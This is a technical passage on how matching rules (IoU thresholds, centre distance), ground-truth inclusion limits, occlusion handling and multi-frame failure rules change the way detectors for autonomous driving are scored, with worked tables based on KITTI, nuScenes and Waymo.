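Many newer detectors return a three-dimensional box in metres, so testers can calculate IoU from either the outlines seen from above or the volumes. *Object Detection Evaluation*, the overview page of KITTI's object benchmarks, lists separate benchmarks for flat image boxes, top-view boxes and 3D boxes. *Language-Guided 3D Object Detection in Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the 3D version, unlike the top view, also takes into account the accuracy of the box's height.

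For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a top-view IoU threshold of 0.7 allows the box to be off by 0.79 metres lengthwise or 0.32 metres sideways. At a threshold of 0.5, the limits are 1.5 and 0.6 metres. These limits are the same at every distance, whereas a threshold on the 2D image box allows a larger error in metres the farther away the car is.

The next table compares the three measures for such a car. The car is 1.5 metres tall and stands directly ahead, with its rear 20 metres from a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the ground. The predicted box always has the right dimensions.

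| Error in the predicted box | Flat image IoU | Top-view IoU | 3D IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m too far away | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 m too far to one side | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 m too high | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 m too far away, 0.1 m to one side and 0.1 m too high | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

An error of 2 metres in distance barely changes the flat box's IoU, and an error in height doesn't change the top-view IoU at all. When several small errors occur together, the 3D IoU is the lowest, because each error reduces the shared volume. At a threshold of 0.7, a box with the errors in the bottom row would pass KITTI's top-view benchmark and fail the 3D one. So "IoU above 0.7" defines a match only if the tester also states which IoU.

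The top-view and 3D scores are the same whether a box is displaced along the road towards the tester's vehicle or away from it. An error of 0.79 metres in either direction gives a score of 0.7, but only a box placed too far away overstates how much road is free. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that the predicted distance never exceed the true one.

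Heading errors can lower the score as well. If a detector gets the position and size of the 4.5-metre car right but turns its box by 90 degrees, the top-view IoU is 0.25. Turning the box by 180 degrees leaves the IoU at 1, even though the software now treats an oncoming car as one driving away.

Because strictness varies so much, researchers often report results at more than one threshold. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) gives KITTI's 3D results for cars at 0.7 and 0.5. *Language-Guided 3D Object Detection in Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* uses two sets of thresholds that vary by class, on the grounds that a single threshold is unreasonable for objects of such different volumes.

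### Matching by the distance between centres

*nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, counts a prediction as a match if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, instead of using IoU. It calculates AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the same four limits.

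One argument for matching boxes by centre distance instead of IoU is that it separates finding an object from judging its size and heading. Another is that it works for small objects. A pedestrian's outline seen from above may be only 0.6 metres across, so a box half a metre off hardly overlaps it. Because cameras estimate distance poorly, a camera-based detector can appear to find no pedestrians at all under IoU matching. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) adds that a laser scanner mounted low on a bicycle returns only a few points from partly hidden objects, which makes IoU unstable.

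The table gives the IoU at each of the four limits for a box that has the right size and heading but is off by exactly that limit along the object's length.

| Distance between centres | Car, 4.5 m long | Truck, 12 m long | Pedestrian, 0.6 m across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 1 m | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 m | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 m | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 |

For a car, the 2-metre limit is more lenient than an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the truck, it is slightly stricter than a threshold of 0.7, which allows a shift of 2.1 metres. These last two rules allow the same shift for a vehicle 11.3 metres long. Switching from the 0.7 threshold to the 2-metre limit therefore relaxes the test for cars and tightens it for long trucks.

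Sideways errors deserve more care because they can put a car in the wrong lane. If a car is 1.8 metres wide, an equally wide box centred 1.9 metres to its side doesn't touch it but still counts as a match at the 2-metre limit. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a box in the middle of the neighbouring lane would count at the 4-metre limit. The nuScenes benchmark compensates by averaging over four limits, so such a box earns credit at only one of them. It also separately measures errors in matched boxes, such as position, size, heading and velocity, and gives these errors half the weight in its overall score.

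A scenario test that needs a single verdict has no such second half unless the tester adds one. The bicycle study counts misses and false positives at one operating point, with a confidence of at least 0.3 and a match within 2 metres. To make a single match rule stricter without changing the distance limit, Hoss suggests adding a penalty when the predicted velocity, heading or class disagrees with the true one, so that a nearby box with the wrong heading no longer matches.

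Another advantage of a limit in metres is that people can judge it by the harm an error of that size could cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues) gives a tracker full marks for position if its average error is below 0.8 metres, which it relates to the step a pedestrian would take to avoid a collision. It gives none above 2.5 metres, roughly the misjudgement that could lead to minor injuries. The bounds apply to an average, so they aren't a match rule for single boxes, but the 4-metre limit of nuScenes is well above both.

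### When the detector finds only the back of a truck

Hoss's example of a truck detected only at its rear end shows what both kinds of rule measure. If the truck is 12 metres long and the predicted box has the right width and covers exactly the last r metres, then seen from above, the IoU is r/12 and the centres are (12 − r)/2 metres apart.

With r = 3 metres, the IoU is 0.25 and the centres are 4.5 metres apart, so the box fails both IoU thresholds and all four nuScenes centre-distance limits. A matching box would have to cover more than 4 metres of the truck under the 4-metre limit, more than 6 metres at an IoU threshold of 0.5, more than 8 metres under the 2-metre limit, and more than 8.4 metres at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

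A box of the full 12 metres placed 2.1 metres too far ahead passes at an IoU threshold of 0.7, but it overstates the following vehicle's free road by 2.1 metres. The short box gives the right distance, so the rule rejects the box that is more useful to a vehicle behind the truck. For a vehicle about to overtake or merge in front of the truck, the full box is more useful, because the short one leaves 9 metres of truck looking like empty road.

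This length error would barely affect a test on 2D image boxes. A camera directly behind the truck sees only its rear, so the short box and the full box project to nearly the same rectangle, and the test would count the truck as found.

### Where 0.5 and 0.7 come from

The 0.5 threshold spread from PASCAL VOC, a competition in recognising 20 kinds of everyday object in photographs. Its organisers set the threshold low to allow for inaccuracy in the hand-drawn ground-truth boxes. For example, it is partly subjective where to draw the box around a person with arms and legs spread.

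The KITTI driving benchmark uses the PASCAL criteria but requires more overlap for cars. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the page for its image benchmark, sets the minimum at 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The page gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that annotators can place the edges of a rigid, boxy car more consistently than those of a walking person. A pedestrian is also narrower, so the same overlap requirement allows a smaller error in metres.

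Human labels for the same object differ. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) compared the original boxes in PASCAL images with new ones made by annotators who clicked on each object's outermost points. The two boxes had an IoU above 0.7 for 94% of objects. If one set of boxes had been a detector's output, the other 6% would have failed KITTI's rule for cars.

The researchers then inspected 100 cases with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7. They preferred the new box in 21% and the PASCAL box in 23%, and could not decide in 56%. Most of the objects in these cases were partly hidden, with a small part such as a foot or a wheel visible some way from the rest. The comparison covers all kinds of objects, so the percentages for cars alone may differ.

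A lenient threshold can't compensate for a missing label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares PASCAL VOC's labels with new annotations to find errors. In the training images, at a probability threshold of 0.5, it counts 1,835 missing boxes, 1,120 misaligned boxes and 29 wrong classes.

When the ground truth is slightly wrong, its error can add to the detector's. Suppose a hand-drawn label lies 30% of a car's length too far forward, and the detector's box lies another 30% ahead of that. The detector's box has an IoU of 0.54 with the label, so it counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5, but its IoU with the car is 0.25. At that threshold, a box can lie up to two thirds of a car's length from the car's true position, or 3 metres for a 4.5-metre car, and still match a label whose own IoU with the car is at least 0.5.

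In a simulated scene, the position of each car is exact, so the reason for PASCAL's leniency mostly disappears. The falsification studies kept the 0.5 threshold anyway, and comparability with other work seems to be the only justification. However, a box drawn around the projected corners of a simulated car, as in the CARLA tutorial, can be larger than the car's outline, because the bodywork is rounded and doesn't reach the corners. If the projected box is 10% wider and taller than the outline, a detector that traces the outline perfectly scores an IoU of only 0.83, leaving aside whether boxes should cover hidden parts of a car. At a threshold of 0.7, that uses up a good part of the tolerance, and a tester might record failures caused by the way the simulator draws its boxes. This matters much less at 0.5.

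### Why a misplaced box counts twice

The tester counts the unpaired boxes in both the detector's output and the ground truth. If a detected box falls just short of the threshold, it and the ground-truth box both stay unpaired, so a single mistake counts as two failures.

With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a small shift in a box can change a scene's F1 from 1 to 0. If a picture contains one car and the detector's correctly sized box lies 32% of the car's width to one side, the IoU is 0.52 and F1 is 1. At 34%, the IoU is 0.49 and F1 is 0, although a planning module would treat the two boxes much the same.

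The F1 rule used by Kim and colleagues can also reward a detector for leaving a box out. A picture with four cars and one misplaced box fails, but it passes if the detector draws no box for that car. A developer who tuned a detector against this rule could improve its results by discarding uncertain boxes, but the planner would lose a rough warning that a car was there.

The double count has exceptions. A misplaced box may overlap a neighbouring car enough to match it instead. KITTI also doesn't count predicted boxes below a minimum height as false positives. In its "moderate" category, the minimum is 25 pixels. If a car is 30 pixels tall and the predicted box is centred on it but has only two thirds of its height and width, the IoU is 0.44. The car counts as a miss, but the box is only 20 pixels tall, so it doesn't count as a false positive.

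### Detectors change places when the threshold changes

*How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) uses a made-up example to show how the choice of IoU threshold can reverse a comparison between detectors. In a scene with five people, detector A finds four with an IoU of 0.8 each, and B finds four with an IoU of 0.55 each. C finds only one, with an IoU of 1. D finds all five, but with an IoU of 0.3 each. If none of them draws any other boxes, their F1 scores are as follows:

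| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A and B are indistinguishable. D is the best detector at 0.25 but the worst at 0.5. C is the best at 0.85, even though it misses four out of five people.

The threshold also affects how real detectors rank. When Nguyen and colleagues varied it for established detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, some moved from high to low ranks or the reverse. They call the usual threshold of 0.5 "rather arbitrary" and know of no formal justification for preferring it.

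Driving data give similar results. The 3D box leaderboard for KITTI-360, a successor to KITTI, lists AP at IoU thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 on the page *Semantic Scene Understanding*. At 0.25, the detector VoteNet scores 30.61 and BoxNet 23.59, but at 0.5 BoxNet is ahead, 4.08 to 3.40. That reversal may mean little, because the gap is small and both scores are very low. The drop between thresholds is more informative. The top entry falls from 37.12 to 4.64, so most of what counts as a detection at the lower threshold no longer counts at the higher one.

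The choice between IoU and centre distance has a comparable effect. The nuScenes team compared MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, with two detectors that use laser scans. With KITTI's IoU thresholds, MonoDIS and the other camera-based detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so the researchers couldn't rank them. With a 2-metre centre-distance threshold, MonoDIS was clearly the best camera-based detector and beat both laser-based ones on bicycles.

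Averaged over classes and limits, MonoDIS reached 30.4% and the laser-based detector PointPillars 30.5%. But the matched boxes from MonoDIS were on average 0.74 metres off, against 0.52 metres for PointPillars. An error of 0.74 metres along the length of a 4.5-metre car gives a top-view IoU of 0.72, which leaves almost no room under a 0.7 threshold for any error in width, size or heading. The researchers expect that IoU matching would widen the gap.

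To find out which thresholds give sensible rankings, Nguyen and colleagues ran 10,000 trials. In each, they simulated a set of true boxes and 20 sets of predictions, each worse than the one before, with larger shifts and more misses and false positives. They then counted how many pairs of prediction sets a score put in the wrong order. F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 got 10.0% of the pairs wrong on average, with wide variation between trials. F1 at the best single threshold got 7.3% wrong, and F1 averaged over almost the whole range of thresholds got 2.2% wrong.

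The best threshold also depended on the data. It was around 0.4 in the simulated test and around 0.8 on COCO, but on COCO the researchers had no known ranking, so they judged thresholds by agreement with a score they themselves favour. Strict thresholds were also more sensitive to imperfect labels. When the researchers moved the true boxes slightly, keeping an IoU of at least 0.9 with the originals, ranking errors rose substantially at high thresholds.

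COCO's benchmark already averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 to reward accurate boxes. Averaging this way would be a very strict test for single scenes. For a picture with one car, average F1 is the share of the ten thresholds that the box's IoU exceeds. To pass Kim and colleagues' mark of 0.8, the box would need an IoU above 0.9. In the top view, that allows a shift of 24 centimetres along a 4.5-metre car.

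OSPA, the score that Nguyen and colleagues favour, has no matching threshold. It matches predicted boxes to true boxes to minimise the total of 1 − IoU over the matches, adds 1 for each unmatched box, and divides by the number of boxes in the larger set. In the simulated test it put 2.0% of the pairs in the wrong order.

This score also removes the double count. With four cars and three perfect boxes, adding a fourth box with an IoU of 0.45 gives an error of 0.14, while leaving it out gives 0.25, so drawing the rough box is now better than drawing none. A falsification study would still have to choose the error at which a scene fails. For a scene with one car and one box, the error is 1 − IoU, so an error limit of 0.5 is the same rule as an IoU threshold of 0.5.

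## Which vehicles must the detector find?

A match rule applies only to vehicles on the ground-truth list, so someone has to decide which vehicles to include. Driving benchmarks usually leave out a vehicle because it is too small or too far away, because something hides too much of it, or because too much of it lies outside the image.

### The limits in KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo

KITTI sorts its labelled objects into three difficulty levels. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* gives the limits.

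| Level | Minimum box height | Most occlusion allowed | Most truncation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

KITTI ranks all methods on the moderate difficulty level. It includes the hard level only for reference, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes at that level, which limits recall to 98%.

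The distance at which a vehicle appears a given number of pixels tall depends on the camera and the vehicle's height. An object of height H at distance Z appears f × H / Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. KITTI's focal length is about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at 27 metres and 25 pixels tall at 43 metres. A bus 3 metres tall stays above 25 pixels out to 86 metres.

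The distance at which a car falls below a pixel limit depends on the camera. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes front cameras with a 70-degree field of view and images 1,600 pixels wide, which implies a focal length of roughly 1,140 pixels. In those images, a 1.5-metre-tall car is 25 pixels tall at 69 metres. A tester who uses KITTI's 25-pixel limit in a simulator with a different camera therefore changes which cars the detector must find.

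The nuScenes benchmark sets its limits in metres. d3d, a software library for 3D detection, copies the official settings: 50 metres for cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles, 40 metres for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and 30 metres for traffic cones and barriers. The dataset also labels objects well past these limits, including cars 80 metres away and farther.

Each nuScenes label also records visibility. According to *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes*, a tutorial from the labelling company Scale AI, this is the fraction of the object's pixels that can be seen over all six cameras, sorted into four bins from 0–40% to 80–100%. The benchmark doesn't use these bins to decide which objects a detector must find. It keeps an object if at least one laser or radar point falls on it, and Fong and colleagues concede that this may unfairly penalise camera-only methods for objects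 that no camera can see. However, *nuScenes* reports that the team left out every object beyond 50 metres or less than 40% visible when training one camera-only baseline.

Waymo's dataset has two difficulty levels, which its *3D Detection* page defines by the number of laser points on a vehicle. A vehicle with more than five points belongs to Level 1, unless its label already marks it as Level 2, and a vehicle with one to five points belongs to Level 2. Vehicles with no points aren't counted. The Level 2 score covers both levels and decides the ranking. Waymo reports results separately for 0–35 metres, 35–50 metres and all distances beyond 50 metres. For detectors that work on 2D images, Waymo's *2D Detection* page defines the levels by the mark in the label alone.

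The next table shows which cars each benchmark would require a detector to find. Each car is 1.5 metres tall, appears in a picture from KITTI's camera, and has more than five laser points and no Level 2 mark unless the row gives a different number.

| Car | KITTI easy | KITTI moderate | KITTI hard | nuScenes | Waymo Level 1 | Waymo Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m away, in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
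| 35 m away, in full view | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 45 m away, in full view | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 m away, in full view | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 m away, difficult to see, three laser points | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20 m away, 40% outside the image | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a picture contains the cars at 20, 35 and 45 metres and the detector finds the nearer two. KITTI's moderate limits exclude the farthest car, so the detector has found every car it had to find, and F1 is 1. Under the nuScenes limit all three cars count, so the detector has missed one and the picture fails both the F1 rule and the 0.75 rule.

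Fong and colleagues complain that KITTI has no overall score, so most papers compare results for cars at the moderate difficulty level and effectively ignore much of the dataset. They add that some users may pick whichever level favours their method.

### What happens to a vehicle that does not count

A tester can exclude a vehicle by deleting it from the ground truth or by marking it as ignored. If the tester deletes it, detecting the vehicle counts as a false positive because the detector's box has no match in the ground truth. If the tester marks it as ignored, detecting it counts as neither a true positive nor a false positive.

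In the three-car picture, KITTI's easy level requires only the car at 20 metres. If the tester ignores the other two cars, the detector has one match and no errors. If the tester deletes their labels instead, the box on the car at 35 metres becomes a false positive, F1 drops to 0.67, and the picture fails because the detector found a real car that it wasn't required to find.

For almost five years, KITTI's evaluation program applied the minimum height to the ground truth but not to the detector's boxes, so boxes 25 to 39 pixels tall led to false positives at the easy level. The organisers corrected the program in April 2017. KITTI also has "don't care" labels for regions with unlabelled objects, which its team added in July 2012, according to the project's site, cvlibs. A box in such a region is not a false positive.

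The script in the CARLA tutorial removes a car from the ground truth even if only 2% of its length is outside the picture, although KITTI would still class that car as easy. A tester who counts false positives against the script's boxes without an ignore rule will penalise a detector for finding real cars at the edge of the picture.

Even with an ignore rule, a vehicle near a limit can count as an error when the detector places it close enough to match. Suppose a car is 49 metres away and the detector puts it at 51. If the tester applies a 50-metre limit to both lists, only the true car remains and it counts as a miss. If the distances are swapped, only the detection remains and it counts as a false positive. Hoss describes this case for a pedestrian at the border of a tested area and suggests that a tester could use a soft border, which accepts a box just outside it if the box completes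 a match.

Excluding some objects from scoring can change a detector's score more than improving the detector would. The laser-based detector PointPillars had an AP of 1% on bicycles in the nuScenes benchmark. The AP rose to 30% when the nuScenes team counted only predicted and ground-truth boxes on roads and pavements. The team attributed the difference to bicycles away from the road, which tend to be parked and largely hidden.

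### How a simulator measures occlusion

KITTI's occlusion levels are human judgements. TensorFlow, which redistributes the data, lists them as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. A simulator can measure how much of a vehicle is hidden, but the tester still has to decide what percentage counts as partly occluded.

The most direct way to measure a car's visibility is to count its pixels. The simulator renders the car alone and counts the pixels it fills, then renders the whole scene with a separate colour for each object and counts the pixels that still show the car. If a car fills 8,000 pixels alone and 3,000 in the scene, it is 37.5% visible and would fall into the lowest nuScenes bin. This method needs a separate colour for each car, which the filter by Chaar and colleagues doesn't provide.

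Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset*, a set of simulated drives, records such a pixel share for every object, along with a separate truncation ratio. The pixel share doesn't depend on truncation, so a car that is half outside the image with nothing in front of it has a share of 1 and a truncation of 0.5. The tester should look at both, because a car that is half outside the image and has half of the rest hidden is only a quarter visible but could still qualify for KITTI's hard level.

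A depth test takes less computation, since it needs no extra rendering for each car. The simulator stores the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel. The tester projects points of the car into the image and compares each point's distance with the stored one. If the stored distance is smaller, something is in front of the point, possibly the car itself. When the camera looks straight at the rear of a car, the four front corners of its bounding box lie behind the car's own bodywork, so a test on the eight corners would count half of an unobstructed car as hidden. Allowing a tolerance of one car length fixes this, but the test then misses another car standing less than that distance in front.

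The third method traces lines of sight from the camera to the car and checks what they hit. Using more lines improves the estimate but takes longer, and the lines can miss a small visible part of the car.

### What a scenario program guarantees

Scenic lets a tester require that an object be visible, but what this guarantees depends on the version. The original version checked only the field of view and ignored occlusion. The current version, according to Scenic's *Visibility System*, requires the object to be within the viewer's viewing angles and visible distance, and checks this with ray tracing that can account for occlusion.

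The check still allows much of the car to be out of the camera's view. According to Scenic's reference pages, an object counts as visible if its position, normally its centre, is visible. A car can therefore pass with its front half outside the picture or behind a wall. The check rules out cars that nobody could see, but it does not place a car in a particular KITTI level or nuScenes bin. To assign one, the tester has to measure how much of the car is visible in the rendered picture.

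Kim and colleagues set a stricter condition in their one-car scenario. Their program places the car on the traffic island within the camera's view, then requires the whole car to be inside the view region and between 5 and 20 metres away. In an image from a camera like KITTI's, a 1.5-metre-tall car at 20 metres is 54 pixels tall, which is above the easy minimum. These conditions rule out nearly all the usual reasons to excuse a miss, so the 34.7% failure rate in that scenario is harder to dismiss. They may still allow a partly cropped car, because the view region in that version of Scenic is a flat sector on the ground and doesn't account for the bottom edge of the image, which can cut off the wheels of a very close car.

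### Boxes around a half-hidden car

A partly hidden car has two correct boxes. The full-extent (amodal) box surrounds the whole car, including the hidden part. The visible-part (modal) box surrounds only what shows in the picture.

Suppose a wall hides the left half of a car whose full-extent box is 100 pixels wide and 50 tall. The detector draws a 50-pixel-wide box that exactly fits the visible half. The two boxes share 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.5. The three SqueezeDet studies require an IoU above 0.5, so the car counts as missed and the box as a false positive. If it is the only car in the picture, F1 is 0, the same as if the detector had missed the car and drawn a box around a tree.

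The verdict depends more on which part of the car is hidden than on how much of it is hidden. The next table compares a perfect visible-part box with a full-extent ground-truth box. The car fills its box completely to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What hides the car | Share visible | IoU | Verdict above 0.5 | Verdict above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall over the left fifth | 80% | 0.80 | Match | Match |
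| A low barrier over the bottom third | 67% | 0.67 | Match | Miss |
| A wall over the left half | 50% | 0.50 | Miss | Miss |
| A pillar over the middle half | 50% | 1.00 | Match | Match |
| A bush over the lower left quarter | 75% | 1.00 | Match | Match |

The pillar and the second wall hide the same number of pixels. But with the pillar, both ends of the car still show, so the visible-part box is as large as the full-extent box.

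A detector learns the box convention of its training labels. If those labels cover only the visible part of each car, but the simulator's boxes cover its full projected extent, the test will record a failure on every car with one side well covered. Retraining would remove these failures without making the detector any better at seeing cars. The reverse mismatch gives the same IoU. Similarly, if half of a car's ground-truth box lies outside the image, a detector that can draw boxes only within the image can't exceed an IoU of 0.5.

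A planner needs to know how much road a car occupies, including the part behind the wall, which favours the full-extent box. But the detector has to estimate the hidden part, and a wrong estimate for a long van is worse than an accurate box around its visible end. The visible-part box can make a car seem too far away when software estimates distance from where the car touches the road. The barrier in the table raises the bottom edge by a third of the box's height, as in the earlier example of a box drawn too high, so a car 20 metres away again appears to be 30 metres away.

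A simulator can produce both a full-extent box, from the car's position, and a visible-part box, from the outermost pixels that show the car. A tester could accept a prediction that matches either, so that detectors aren't penalised for the kind of box they were trained to draw. But a detector that always drew the visible-part box would then pass even when the test vehicle was about to hit the hidden part of the car.

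### Overlapping cars and non-maximum suppression

Most detectors produce several candidate boxes for each object and then delete the surplus in a step called non-maximum suppression, which aims to leave one box per object. The step keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If two cars overlap in the picture, it can delete the second car's box.

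If two cars have full-extent boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, and the rear car's box is 30 pixels to the right of the front car's, the boxes have an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54. If the network draws both boxes perfectly but scores the front car higher, a program with a suppression limit of 0.5 deletes the rear car's box, and the test records a miss.

If the detector drew boxes around only the visible parts of cars, the program would keep both boxes, because the visible strip of the rear car is 30 pixels wide and doesn't overlap the front car's box. But the strip's IoU with the rear car's full-extent ground-truth box is 0.3, which is too low for a match, so the rear car counts as missed with either kind of box.

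Raising the suppression limit to 0.6 would keep the rear car's full-extent box, but it would also keep duplicates. If only the front car were in the picture and the network drew the same two boxes, the second would be a surplus box on empty road. The program would treat both cases the same way because it compares only positions and scores, which are identical in the two. A higher limit therefore reduces missed cars in test scenes with dense traffic but increases duplicates in scenes with a single car.

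Suppression may explain part of the fall in recall that Fremont and colleagues measured on overlapping cars, but their scores don't distinguish cars that the network never found from cars whose boxes were suppressed. To tell them apart, a tester can rerun the detector without suppression and look for a box that fits the missed car well. Detectors that suppress boxes in the top view largely avoid the problem, because two cars can't occupy the same ground.

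### When a hidden car should count

A rule based on the visible share treats all cars that are 20% visible alike. Their importance to the vehicle can differ completely.

Suppose the vehicle carrying the detector is approaching a stopped car, and just beyond it is another stopped car with only a strip of its roof visible. The vehicle has to stop for the nearer car anyway, so as long as the detector finds that one, missing the farther car makes no difference, at least until the nearer car drives off or the vehicle pulls out to overtake.

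Suppose a van is parked at the roadside 30 metres ahead and a car drives out from behind it at 5 metres per second, across the vehicle's path. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop, as calculated in the next part, so it has less than 4 metres to spare and must react within a quarter of a second of the car's nose appearing. If the car is 4.5 metres long, 40% of it is visible after 0.36 seconds. A test that excludes cars less than 40% visible therefore doesn't require the detector to find this car until it is too late for the vehicle to stop. If the detector finds the car at that moment, and the car blocks the lane, the vehicle hits it at about 16 km/h.

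No detector can find a car that is completely hidden in the single image it receives. Hoss lists other ways a driving system can handle hidden cars. The tracker can keep the car in memory from earlier frames, radar beams can pass under a truck, and the planner can assume that there is a road user behind every obstruction. If the planner makes that assumption, the perception test does not need to require hidden cars, but otherwise excluding them means that no test covers the danger. Which objects the detector must find therefore depends partly on the rest of the software.

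Excluding objects as irrelevant also carries a risk. Hoss gives the example of a pedestrian who is outside the tested area but may be running towards the junction.

### A distance limit from the stopping distance

One way to choose a distance limit is to ask how far ahead the vehicle must see a stationary car in order to stop before it. During the reaction time t, the vehicle keeps its speed v and covers v × t. It then brakes at a constant rate a and covers v² / (2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

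d = v × t + v² / (2a).

At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, and again for a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 m/s², as on a wet road. The last column gives the height of a 1.5-metre-tall car in KITTI's camera image at the distance in the second column.

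| Speed | 0.5 s and 6 m/s² | 1 s and 4 m/s² | Height of the car in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 17 m | 109 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 38 m | 47 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 84 m | 21 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 124 m | 14 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 199 m | 9 pixels |

A fixed limit of 50 metres equals the stopping distance at 78 km/h under the first set of assumptions and at 59 km/h under the second. At 30 km/h, it is five times the stopping distance, so a search would report a missed car 45 metres away even though the vehicle could travel for another four seconds before it had to brake. At 100 km/h, a detector that finds every car within 50 metres and none beyond would get a perfect score, but a vehicle relying on it would hit a stationary car at about 66 km/h.

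KITTI's pixel limits have the same weakness at shorter range. The moderate level covers vehicles up to 43 metres away, which is enough at speeds up to 72 km/h, and the easy level covers vehicles up to 27 metres away, which is enough up to 55 km/h.

The nuScenes limit suits the driving in the dataset but is poorly suited to motorways. *nuScenes* reports that its cars averaged 16 km/h in Boston and Singapore, a speed from which a vehicle stops within 4 metres. Hays, Ramanan and Kong (2022) argue that benchmarks such as nuScenes underemphasise distant objects, which vehicles at highway speeds must detect in time to brake. One reason is that distant objects are hard to label, since almost half of those beyond 50 metres contain no laser points. Extending the limit would therefore not be enough in a benchmark like Waymo's, which drops vehicles without laser points. Simulated ground truth includes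 these vehicles, so a tester can require the detector to find a car at 120 metres if the driving speed makes that necessary.

The falsification studies of SqueezeDet test it on still pictures, which don't show how fast the camera car is moving. To use a stopping distance, the tester must therefore assume a speed for that car, and the assumed speed becomes part of the failure rule. At 54 km/h, the limit is 26 metres, and every car in Kim and colleagues' one-car scenario is within it.

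The stopping distance is also a minimum, because it assumes emergency braking for a stationary object. At 30 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 22 metres instead of 10. The detector must find oncoming cars from even farther away. Suppose a car approaches in the vehicle's own lane and both travel at 54 km/h. The vehicle needs three seconds and 26 metres to stop, and the other car covers 45 metres in that time if it doesn't brake. The detector must then find it at 71 metres, well outside the 50-metre limit, even at a city speed. Some researchers therefore replace the single distance with a safety zone computed from the motion of both vehicles.

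## How many frames must go wrong before it is a failure?

A vehicle's camera records many frames a second, and a detector that misses a car in one frame often finds it in the next. A failure rule for moving scenes therefore needs a limit on how often, or for how long, the detector may miss the car.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 15 metres per second towards a stopped car and records 20 frames in two seconds. In one run, the detector misses the car in frames 5 and 15, and in another it misses the car in frames 10 and 11. Recall is 0.90 in both runs. But the vehicle moves 1.5 metres between frames, so the longest distance it travels between detections is 3 metres in the first run and 4.5 metres in the second. If the detector misses five frames in a row, that distance is 9 metres.

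A tracker can bridge such gaps. The one in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, which drops a car only after nine misses in a row, would keep tracking through both runs. But a tracker can't start until the detector first finds the car. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway that the detector finds only 10 frames later, when a collision may already have happened.

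Scattered misses can be worse than consecutive ones. If a tracker accepts a new car only after three detections in a row, and the detector misses the car in every third frame, the tracker never accepts it, even though no gap is longer than one frame.

### Five rules for a run of frames

Testers who need one verdict on a whole run can choose among several rules:

- Any missed frame fails the run.
- The run fails if the detector misses the car too many times in a row.
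- The run fails if the detector misses too many frames within some window. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, suggest a relaxed rule of this kind for an object's class, which has to be right in at least 4 of 5 frames.
- The run fails if the first detection comes too long after the car appears.
- The run fails if the longest gap between detections lasts too many seconds.

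The table applies the first four to runs of 20 frames at 10 frames a second, using limits chosen for illustration. At a constant frame rate, a limit on the longest gap fails the same runs as a limit on consecutive misses.

| Missed frames | Recall | Any miss | Two misses in a row | Fewer than 4 found in any 5 frames | First detection after more than 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15 | 0.90 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
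| 10, 11 | 0.90 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 5, 7 | 0.90 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1, 2 | 0.90 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.80 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

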